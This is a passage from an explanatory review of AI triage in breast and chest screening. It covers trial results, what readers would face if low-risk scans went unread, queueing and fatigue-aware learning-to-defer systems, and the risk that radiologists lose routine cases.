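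Radiologists still read every scan. The software tagged 56.7% of the scans "normal" in their reading list. For the most suspicious scans, it provided a *safety net*. The radiologist first read the scan without help. If she judged it normal, the software displayed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider. It gave no prediction on the remaining scans.

Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the new software or their usual viewer. The researchers put a scan in the AI group if at least one of its two readers had used the software, and in the control group if neither had. They estimated that radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000.

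The two groups were hard to compare because radiologists could choose which viewer to use. Some read the scans tagged normal in the new software, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious images. This left the control group with more of the difficult scans. Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and changed their planned analysis to give the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given who read them and whether the software had tagged them normal. Before this adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so more than half of the reported difference depends on it. Several other methods gave similar results, but a randomised trial would not have needed the correction.

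Some of the additional cancers may also have been harmless. Of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women, about 0.6 per 1,000 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that doesn't always become invasive. Only follow-up over several years can show how many of these women benefited.

In the AI group, the safety net displayed 2,233 alerts. Radiologists changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The tag may have led radiologists to miss some cancers, perhaps because they looked less carefully at scans tagged as normal. They found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged scans in the AI group and 25 among the 107,164 tagged scans in the control group. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. But the counts are small, the radiologists chose which viewer to use, and they sent tagged scans to a consensus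 conference about equally often in both groups.

### What full automation would leave

If nobody read the tagged scans, radiologists would read only the other 43%. The table compares those scans with the full set. Its first row gives the paper's own figures, and the other rows are calculated from the paper's counts for both groups combined.

| | Tagged normal | Other scans | All scans |
|---|---|---|---|
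| Share of scans | 56.7% | 43.3% | 100% |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.1% | 20.4% | 11.8% |
| Women recalled, per 1,000 | 11.7 | 81.4 | 41.9 |
| Cancers found, per 1,000 | 0.17 | 14.2 | 6.2 |
| Recalls that found cancer | 1.5% | 17.4% | 14.9% |

Cancer would be more than twice as common among the remaining scans as in the full set. This differs from Leibig and colleagues' referred scans because the remainder in PRAIM includes the scans the software considered most suspicious. Even so, only about 14 of every 1,000 remaining women would have a detected cancer, far below the rate at which the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss rare targets, usually disappears.

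Radiologists would also disagree or have doubts more often. They sent one in five of the remaining scans to a consensus conference, compared with about one in eight of all scans. The tagged scans made up 57% of the total but only 25% of the conferences and 16% of the recalls. Removing them would therefore reduce first readings by a much larger share than conferences or recalls.

Reading time would also fall by less than the number of scans. Eisemann and colleagues measured it only in the AI group, where the software tagged 59.4% of scans. The mean time was 39 seconds for a tagged scan and 67 seconds for any other. The average over all scans in the group was therefore

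0.594 × 39 + 0.406 × 67 = 50 seconds

Tagged scans account for 23 of these 50 seconds, so removing them would save about 46% of reading time. The average time per remaining scan would rise by a third, from 50 to 67 seconds. For 1,000 scans, one radiologist's reading time would fall from about 14 hours to 7.6, with 406 scans left to read.

These calculations assume that radiologists would read the remaining scans at the same speed as before. They also use reading times from radiologists who could see the tag, which may have sped up their reading. The software also listed tagged scans separately for quick reading. If radiologists who couldn't see the tag took as long on these scans as on the others, removing them would save 59% of the time compared with ordinary reading. The 67 seconds is uncertain too, because some radiologists moved difficult scans to another viewer, where the researchers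 couldn't time them.

Eisemann and colleagues estimated the effect of automation by treating every tagged scan as normal, whatever the radiologists had decided. Detection in the AI group was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls were 15.0% lower. Recalls fell because the calculation excluded the 1,905 recalls that radiologists in the AI group had made from tagged scans. It also excluded the 20 cancers those recalls had found. The estimate doesn't include cancers in tagged scans that radiologists also missed, which are found only later, when a woman develops symptoms or attends her next screening.

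### Counting the cancers that automation would miss

Automating screening adds a missed cancer only if radiologists would have caught it. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) based their method on this comparison in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. They used 114,229 mammograms from one American centre, all read by radiologists. Within a year, 864 women, or 0.76%, received a cancer diagnosis. The researchers gave each scan a risk score using Mirai, an open-source model, and simulated *rule-out*, in which no radiologist reads a scan that scores at or below a threshold.

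| | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Scans ruled out | 36% | 75% |
| Cancers among the ruled-out scans | 49 | 223 |
| Of these, cancers radiologists had caught | 30 | 141 |
| False alarms avoided | 2,444 | 5,803 |
| Cancers among the remaining scans that radiologists had missed | 129 | 66 |

At the higher threshold, the system would rule out 223 women with cancer. Radiologists had not recalled 82 of them either, so rule-out would miss 141 cancers that ordinary reading had caught.

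Radiologists might make up for some of this loss by finding more cancers among the remaining scans. They would have fewer scans to read, cancer would be more common among them, and they would know that the model had not ruled them out. Bernstein and colleagues illustrate this by supposing that radiologists catch 30% of the cancers they had previously missed in these scans. The number of additional missed cancers is then

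141 − 0.30 × 66 = 121 at the higher threshold

30 − 0.30 × 129 = −9 at the lower one

At the lower threshold, the gain would more than cover the loss, because radiologists would need to find only 23% of the 129 cancers to break even. At the higher threshold, they could not break even, because finding all 66 would still leave 75 more missed cancers than before. The 30% is hypothetical, and the same changes might also lead radiologists to recall more healthy women.

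Developers often report the *negative predictive value*, the share of ruled-out patients who do not have the disease. This figure can look reassuring when cancer is rare, so it means little without the number of cancers in the ruled-out group. At the higher threshold it was 99.74%, even though the model had ruled out 26% of the women with cancer. Ruling out women at random would have given 99.24%. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reported on a study in which software classed 58% of ordinary mammograms as low risk, with negative predictive values of 99.8% and 99.9% at two thresholds, compared with 99.9% for radiologists.

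Bernstein and colleagues' counts also directly measure how well people do on the cases a model leaves to them. The table is calculated from the counts at the 0.20 threshold.

| | Ruled-out scans | Remaining scans | All scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers per 1,000 | 2.6 | 22.1 | 7.6 |
| Cancers that radiologists caught | 63% | 90% | 83% |
| Healthy women not recalled | 93% | 88% | 92% |
| Radiologists' overall error rate | 6.9% | 11.9% | 8.2% |

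Radiologists made more errors than average on the scans the model did not rule out, but nearly all of these errors were false alarms. They were better at finding cancer in these scans than in the ones the model ruled out. An obvious tumour probably raises the model's score and catches the radiologist's attention, while both miss a tumour that leaves little trace on the image. A single accuracy figure would hide that the remaining scans are harder to clear correctly but have cancers that are easier to find.

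A rule-out system sends radiologists every scan that isn't clearly normal, including those with the most obvious cancers. Decision referral also removes many of the scans with obvious cancers, so radiologists might find a smaller share of the cancers in the scans that remain. The radiologists in Bernstein and colleagues' study also read the full set of scans, without a model marking which were low risk. Their error rates reflect the difficulty of the scans, and could change if radiologists received only the scans a model left to them.

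### Trials that reduce or remove human reading

The largest randomised trial, MASAI, included more than 105,000 women in Sweden. Software sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas, according to ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without the software. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that the AI group required 44% fewer readings than the control group and that radiologists detected 29% more cancers, with no increase in false positives.

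The trial also counted *interval cancers*, which women discover between screenings. These include cancers that the screening missed, so they can reveal errors that detection rates do not. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The researchers concluded that the new arrangement was no worse than double reading by this measure. But at least one radiologist read every scan in MASAI, so the trial does not show what would happen if nobody read the low-risk ones.

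AITIC, a Spanish trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, came closer to this. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, a page by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, describes the design. The researchers assessed the scans of 31,301 women both by standard double reading and by a second method, in which low-risk scans counted as normal without a radiologist reading them and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Radiologists therefore did read the low-risk scans, but only as part of the standard double reading.

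With the AI strategy, radiologists read 36% of the scans. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that recalls also rose by nearly 15%.

Because both strategies covered the same women, these figures allow a partial comparison of radiologists' performance on the scans the AI left to them. The AI strategy could find cancer only in the 36% of scans that radiologists read, so all 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women came from those scans, or about 20 per 1,000 scans read. Standard reading found 6.3 per 1,000 women across all scans, so it can't have found more than that in the same 36%. On those scans, radiologists using the AI strategy must have found at least 15% more cancers than standard reading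 did. The AI support may explain this, or it may have helped that radiologists had fewer, more suspicious scans to read. The trial changed both at once, so it can't separate their effects.

The rise in recalls also came entirely from the scans that radiologists read. PRAIM estimated that automation would have reduced recalls by 15%, but it based this on decisions radiologists had made while reading every scan. In AITIC, radiologists read only a selected set of scans, and they recalled more women.

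Another design lets the software decide only when a separate measure indicates that its prediction is reliable. Verboom and others tested it in 2025 on 41,469 older Dutch scans, which included 332 screen-detected cancers and 34 interval cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. The software estimated the probability of cancer and how uncertain that estimate was. When the uncertainty was low, the software cleared or recalled the woman by itself; otherwise two radiologists read the scan, whatever the estimated probability, according to the medical news site Healthcare in Europe.

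*AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* reports that this rule left 61.9% of scans to radiologists, a much larger share than in AITIC. Detection and recall rates were similar to those of double reading. The study used past scans, so no woman's care depended on the result. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), one of the researchers said that programmes might eventually send some women home without a radiologist seeing their mammograms, but that "we're not there yet".

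### Consensus conferences and time saved

The effect on workload depends on what happens when the model and a radiologist disagree. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies with about a million scans and compared ways of adding a model to a screening programme. The table gives the pooled results relative to conventional reading, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

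| Use of the model | Cancers detected | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Triage: the model decides how many people read a scan | +2% (−2% to +7%) | −11% (−18% to −4%) |
| The model replaces one of the two readers | −2% (−8% to +5%) | +12% (−10% to +39%) |

Triage cut the number of first readings by 44% to 70%. When a model replaces one of two readers, human readings halve, but any disagreement between the model and the remaining reader needs a third opinion. Sossavi and colleagues warn that this may simply move work from reading to *arbitration*, the settling of disagreements. Skipping arbitration can be worse, as in one study where recalling every woman flagged by either the model or the radiologist raised the recall rate from 13.4% to 25.5%.

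Most of the 13 studies were simulations using past decisions, which especially affects the results for triage. If a simulation marks low-risk scans as normal and keeps the original decisions on the others, neither recalls nor detection can rise. In one such simulation, recalls fell from 3.6% to 2.8%, and detection fell from 8.6 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000. Such simulations cannot show whether radiologists' accuracy changes when they receive only the remaining scans.

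Reducing the number of readings may also save less of a radiologist's working time than it seems to. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) estimated how many person-years the screening work took in Norway's national programme, allowing one minute for each reading. In 2024, the programme's 16 breast centres had about 71 full-time radiologist positions and screened 247,122 women.

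| Task | Person-years | Share of radiologists' total work |
|---|---|---|
| Reading scans | 6.5 | 9% |
| Consensus conferences | 2.9 | 4% |
| Examining recalled women | 6.2 | 9% |

Replacing one of the two readers with a model would cut reading from 6.5 to 3.3 person-years, a saving of only 4.5% of the radiologists' total work, because they spend most of their time on other tasks, such as examining women with symptoms. Even this saving may be too high. The estimate assumes that each reading takes one minute, but the software recorded a mean of 41 seconds, after the researchers excluded readings of more than ten minutes. They chose one minute to allow for work that the software didn't record.

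More recalls could cancel out the time saved. Examining a recalled woman takes a radiologist about an hour, as long as 60 readings. Hovda and colleagues calculate that if the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra examinations would take more time than the model saved. By their figures, the break-even point is a recall rate of about 4.9%. If recalls rose by 15%, as in AITIC, the extra examinations in Norway would take about 0.9 person-years, more than a quarter of the time saved by replacing one reader.

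If the proportions in PRAIM held in Norway, leaving the low-risk scans unread would remove more than half of the readings but save 46% of reading time, or about 3 person-years, because low-risk scans are quicker to read. Replacing one reader would save about the same amount of time.

### Chest X-rays

Similar software sorts chest X-rays into normal images and images for a radiologist to read. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies of such systems in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. The software classified between 15.0% and 99.8% of X-rays as normal without a radiologist, with an average of 42.3% across the datasets. The reviewers conclude that such systems are ready for clinical practice, but they rate five of the 11 studies at high risk of bias. Only two studies collected X-rays as they arrived, and only one of those was large.

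In the large study, which the review's lead author also ran, software sorted 54.8% of 575,549 preventive X-rays as normal. The review reports a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of 100%. The specificity looks doubtful because it implies that all of the roughly 260,000 X-rays left to radiologists, 45% of the total, were abnormal. The reviewers put the usual share at 1% to 20%. They calculated the underlying counts themselves and seem to have treated every X-ray that the software did not clear as abnormal. If so, the figure does not measure how many healthy people's X-rays the radiologists still had to read.

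A high rate of automation can also mean missed disease. The software that sorted 99.8% of X-rays as normal missed a third of the abnormal ones, which made up only three in 1,000 of the set.

The mix of remaining X-rays depends heavily on where the system operates. These figures are calculated from the review's counts for two of its studies.

| | Sorted as normal | Abnormal among all X-rays | Abnormal among those left to radiologists |
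|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | 71.5% | 1.5% | 5.1% |
| Hospital patients, Singapore | 28.6% | 61% | 83% |

Among the visa applicants, disease was more than three times as common in the X-rays left for a radiologist as in the full set, but about 19 of every 20 of those left were still normal. At the Singapore hospital, most of the X-rays were abnormal before the software sorted them, and a radiologist who read only the remainder would find something wrong in five out of six.

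## Workload: queues, fatigue and the loss of routine cases

A radiologist may spend hours a day, for years, reading only the X-rays that software leaves to her. Experiments in which people judge a few dozen cases can't show how that affects her. There may be too few reviewers for the cases a model declines. Reviewers may also become less accurate as hard cases accumulate, and lose skill or judgement once they stop seeing routine ones. Hospitals already report shortages of reviewers, and several studies have measured a decline in accuracy over a day's work. But researchers have tested systems that adapt to queues and fatigue mainly on simulated reviewers, and the radiologists who warn about losing routine cases have argued that it does harm without measuring the effect.

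### Too few reviewers

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. If each reviewer checked 500 posts a day for 20 days a month, they would check 150 million posts in total, or one in 400. Software would have to decide the rest, even when it was unsure. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) puts the UK's shortfall of radiologists at 30% and estimates that 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report.

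Delays can be long even when there are enough reviewers on average. Suppose a doctor can read 10 declined scans an hour and receives 8 an hour. The simplest queueing model, in which arrivals and reading times both vary at random, gives the average time from a scan's arrival to its result:

1 / (scans she can read per hour − scans that arrive per hour) = 1 / (10 − 8) = 0.5 hours

If the declined scans take her 20% longer than the hospital planned, she can read only 8.33 an hour, and the average time rises from half an hour to three hours. If they take a third longer, as in the PRAIM study, she can read only 7.5 an hour, and the queue keeps growing. A hospital that plans its staffing from the average reading time over all scans could therefore badly underestimate the wait.

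Cases are finished sooner when reviewers share a queue. Suppose two doctors can each read 10 scans an hour. If each has a separate queue that receives 8 scans an hour, the average time from a scan's arrival to the end of its reading is 30 minutes. If they share one queue that receives 16 an hour, the average falls to about 17 minutes, because neither doctor is idle while scans wait for the other. Sending each scan to the doctor who is best at that kind of case gives up part of this saving.

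### Choosing cases for a busy review team

Lykouris and Weng's model covers both the choice of cases and the queue. Each post has a harm score for every day it stays on the platform, positive if the post is harmful and negative if it is benign. The software sees only the post's type, such as the features a neural network extracts from it, while a reviewer sees the true score. The system makes three decisions:

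1. When a post arrives, it keeps or removes the post according to the average harm of that type.
2. It decides whether to add the post to the review queue.
3. When a reviewer is free, it chooses which waiting post to show her. Her decision replaces the software's.

Platforms commonly have people review posts whose expected harm lies between two fixed thresholds. Lykouris and Weng object that this average can mislead because it ignores how much posts of the same type vary. They calculate the expected loss from leaving a post to the software. If the software keeps the post up, the expected loss is the average harm across posts of its type, counting benign posts as zero. If the software removes it, the expected loss is the average benefit lost, counting harmful posts as zero. The software chooses the action with the smaller expected loss.

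| Type | Harm scores | Average harm | Expected daily loss without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | half +0.1, half −0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| B | 20% +2, 80% −3 | −2 | 0.4 |

Type A posts are exactly on the border between harmful and benign, so a rule based on average harm would send them to reviewers and leave type B posts to the software. But the expected loss from an unreviewed type B post is eight times that from an unreviewed type A post, because one in five type B posts is seriously harmful.

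The system adds a post to the queue if

weight × expected daily loss × days the post will be viewed ≥ number of similar posts waiting

With a weight of 1 and posts that people view for ten days, the algorithm adds a type A post to the review queue only when no other type A posts are waiting, and a type B post only when no more than four type B posts are waiting. When a reviewer becomes free, she gets a post from the type with the most waiting posts, adjusted to favour types that are quicker to review. The same post might therefore go to a person in a quiet hour and stay with the software in a busy one.

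The timing of reviewers' work matters as well as the amount. In one of Lykouris and Weng's examples, reviewers have just enough capacity to review every post, but they start only after people have stopped viewing the posts, so their reviews prevent no harm.

When users view posts for a long time, a review rule that accounts for the queue has an average excess loss that provably grows with the square root of the longest viewing time. If software alone or reviewers alone make the decisions, the loss grows at least in proportion to that time. The rule also did better in simulations than rules that ignore the queue. Both the proofs and the simulations assume that reviewers never make mistakes.

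The basic rule also requires knowing how harm varies within each type, which the system can learn only from posts that people review. If it mistakenly treats a type as safe and stops sending such posts to people, it gets no labels that would correct the mistake. Lykouris and Weng therefore also queue posts whose labels would help future decisions. Only one such post can wait at a time, so that collecting these labels doesn't use up the reviewers' capacity.

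### A threshold that falls as the queue grows

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* calculates how confident a language model must be for its answer to be used without asking an expert, given the number of queries already waiting for one. In its experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for asking an expert, and 0.03 per round for each waiting query. In each round, one query arrives and the experts have a 35% chance of finishing one. A query that joins the queue behind b others therefore waits an average of (b + 1)/0.35 − 1 rounds.

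The table applies these settings to the last query of a run.

| Queries already waiting | Expected wait, in rounds | Cost of deferring | Defer if the answer's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 0.39 | 61% |
| 3 | 10.4 | 0.56 | 44% |
| 7 | 21.9 | 0.91 | 9% |

An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected loss of 0.40 if the system accepts it. Deferring it has a lower expected loss when no queries are waiting but a higher one when three are, so any fixed threshold would be wrong some of the time. Earlier in a run, deferring a query can also delay later queries, so the threshold can be lower than in the table, and it is never above 69%.

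A moving threshold raises selective risk at busy times, so an error guarantee calculated for a fixed threshold no longer holds. With seven queries waiting, the system would give users an answer with an estimated 90% chance of being wrong. A hospital might prefer to let such cases wait, which in this model means setting a much higher penalty for errors.

As in content moderation, the system learns whether an answer was right only if an expert reviews it. It therefore assumes the lowest plausible accuracy at each confidence level, which makes it defer more until it has enough reviews. Its measure of confidence was how many of 20 generated answers to a question agreed. This worked fairly well for mathematics but poorly for medical questions. When all 20 answers to a medical question agreed, the larger of the two main models was still right only 79% of the time. On the medical questions, a rule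 that took the agreement score at face value had 20 to 65 times the excess loss of the best rule that learned from reviews.

Accounting for the queue made a large difference when experts were slow and none when they could review every query before the next arrived. The experts were simulated, always right, and equally fast on every query. The paper notes that low-confidence queries may also take longer to review. If so, deferring them would take more of the experts' time than the table reflects.

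### Accuracy over a working session

Several studies of radiologists have found that accuracy changes during the day. In a 1997 study of mammogram reading, the share of cancers that radiologists correctly recalled fell from 78% to 66% over 100 continuous readings. A 2020 study of 197 radiologists found that they correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. These studies did not measure the effect of receiving only declined cases. In the galaxy experiment, accuracy did not fall over the 150 declined images, but the session was short compared with a working day.

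Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a system that takes a reviewer's workload into account. They model her accuracy as a function of n, the number of cases she has received in the session. It rises during a warm-up period and then falls along an S-shaped curve:

warm-up: start + (peak − start) · (n / n_peak)²

afterwards: floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k(n − n_mid)))

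Here n_peak is the number of cases at which her accuracy is highest, n_mid is the midpoint of the decline, and k sets how steep the decline is. With one of the example settings and a session of 200 cases, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at about 100% after 10 cases, falls to 85% by case 75 and levels off near 70%.

The system works through a session as follows:

1. It receives a case and the number of cases the person has had so far.
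2. It either accepts the model's answer or passes the case to the person.
3. If the person decides, n goes up by one, and her answer is right with the probability given by the curve.
4. The system scores a point if the final answer is right. By trial and error over many sessions, it learns which choices earn the most points.

A constraint fixes roughly how many cases the person receives. For the model to decide about 40% of cases, the person's share must stay between 55% and 65%. Training increases a penalty on deferring if the share rises above this range, and a penalty on not deferring if it falls below.

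The researchers compared methods by their average accuracy over all levels of coverage. On four image datasets, the new method beat the best existing one by 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points. The next table gives results for CIFAR-100, with each method trained and tested on the same pattern of fatigue.

| Simulated reviewer | Fatigue-aware method | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% accuracy | 79.6% | 78.8% |
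| Normal fatigue | 76.9% | 73.1% |
| Rapid fatigue | 72.4% | 67.4% |

The advantage is larger when the reviewer tires, but the simulation limits what timing can contribute. The reviewer's accuracy on her tenth case is the same whatever the case is and whenever it arrives. If she receives n cases, her expected number of right answers is the sum of the first n values on the curve, whichever cases they are. The best n cases to give her are therefore those the model is most likely to get wrong, as for a reviewer who never tires. Fatigue affects only how many she should receive. Sparing her hard cases when she is tired can't help in this simulation, so at a given coverage the method's advantage must come from finding the model's errors more accurately or from dividing cases differently between sessions.

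All the reviewers in these experiments were simulated, including those in the section titled "Real-world Human Studies", which puts the decline from the 1997 mammography study into the simulator. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that every case adds the same amount of fatigue in their model, although hard cases may be more tiring. The simulation therefore can't show whether people tire faster when most of their cases are hard.

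### Experts whose accuracy drifts

A reviewer's accuracy may not follow a standard curve. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* describes a system that tracks changes in an expert's accuracy from her recent answers. Its network receives each case and whether the expert's last checked answer was right, and it learns to defer less when she is doing badly.

The researchers first looked for such changes among the people who labelled CIFAR-10H. They found nine who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their session. Such drops were rare if the search covered all 2,571 workers. Some may also be due to chance, since a worker with a steady accuracy of 85% would show a drop that large in about one in 40 sessions of 200 pictures.

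The main tests again used simulated experts, whose accuracy followed the curves of three of these workers. Compared with a system that ignored time, the new one raised overall accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7%, from 91.5% to 93.7%, and from 93.9% to 94.8%. When the researchers replayed the workers' real answers instead, the gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest could be due to chance. But they had drawn each worker's curve from the same 200 answers they replayed, so the test doesn't show whether the system could predict that worker's next session.

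Most of the gain came from learning how the expert's accuracy usually changed over a session. Withholding all feedback about her answers reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points. A hospital that knows its staff tire in the late afternoon might therefore get much of the benefit by changing thresholds on a fixed schedule. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from her usual pattern.

A test on chest X-rays used a simulated radiologist based on a 2021 study of doctors in training. The doctors' performance declined over each day, partly recovered after midday breaks and recovered less towards the end of the week. The researchers exaggerated these changes in the simulation to make the differences between methods easier to see, so the size of the improvement is a poor guide to what a hospital could expect. The midday recovery is some evidence for giving reviewers more breaks, one of the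 remedies Nash and colleagues propose, but it doesn't show how many would be enough.

If the system responds to a reviewer's fatigue by rarely deferring to her, it can't tell when she has recovered. The researchers suggest sending her an occasional case to find out, but they did not test this. They also warn that employers could use the record of her answers to monitor her, and recommend using it only to decide when to defer.

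### Losing routine cases

The argument that automation erodes the skills it still depends on goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about people who supervise industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator. Skills fade without practice, so operators may be out of practice when they have to take over, which is when the plant needs unusual skill. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator.

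Nash and colleagues warn that if software reports the normal chest X-rays, radiologists may be left with a larger share of complex or subtle cases, which could increase fatigue and errors. Radiologists also need to see normal X-rays regularly to stay confident in calling an image normal, and their idea of what counts as abnormal may shift if they don't. Trainees could lose the practice they need to recognise a normal image, which some radiologists consider harder than recognising disease.

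Nash and colleagues support these warnings with professional argument rather than data. They are predicting the effects of an arrangement that British hospitals can't yet use, because UK rules require a person to sign every report.

Studies suggest that normal X-rays would not disappear from radiologists' lists. In these studies, software that caught more than 99% of abnormal X-rays correctly cleared only 28% to 67% of normal ones. If 600 of 1,000 X-rays are normal, about 200 to 430 of them would still go to radiologists, making up a third to a half of the remaining list. These would be the normal X-rays that the software flagged as suspicious, so radiologists would still practise telling doubtful normal images from disease but would see few typical ones.

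Parikh and Lexa (2026) write in *Radiologist burnout* that reading many normal screening images in a row helps radiologists remember normal anatomy, and that reading only highly complex studies all day may cause stress. They add that many American practices tie pay to a measure of work that doesn't reflect how complex each case is. A radiologist with only hard cases might therefore earn less for the same hours.

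Parikh and Lexa also describe two surveys from China on AI use and burnout. One covered 6,726 radiologists and found burnout among 40.9% of those who used AI and 38.6% of the others. The other found less burnout among radiologists who had used AI for longer. Neither survey measured whether AI had changed the mix of cases, so they don't test the concern about complex lists. Surveys taken at a single time also can't show whether AI affects burnout, since overworked departments may be more likely to adopt AI. Parikh and Lexa conclude that the evidence is too limited and contradictory to settle whether AI reduces burnout.

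### Giving routine cases back

Nash and colleagues propose keeping a mixed list of cases or giving radiologists a random selection of normal X-rays, but they present no trial of either. If doctors in the screening programme also read a random tenth of the 800 accepted scans, they would read 280 scans instead of 200, an increase of 40%. As a rough estimate from the speeds measured in PRAIM, their total reading time would rise by only about 23%.

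The same 80 scans would serve as a check on the model. Nash and colleagues separately recommend that radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays that software has called normal, because a hospital otherwise has no routine way to discover the software's errors. At a selective risk of 3%, the sample would contain two or three errors a month, so it would take many months to detect a modest change in that rate.

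Adding routine cases might help a radiologist remember what normal looks like, but it could also make her more likely to overlook disease. In the earlier pneumothorax example, 12 to 15 of the 100 declined X-rays showed the disease. Mixing in 100 accepted images would add about two more cases and reduce the share with disease to between 7% and 9%, which is low enough for the prevalence effect to occur.

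Nash and colleagues suggest giving trainees special teaching lists or having them write a second report on X-rays that software has classified as normal. Having trainees report on the audit sample would give them practice and take up less of qualified radiologists' time. But the qualified radiologists would then lose the routine cases meant to keep their own judgement steady, and trainees' mistakes would make the audit less reliable.
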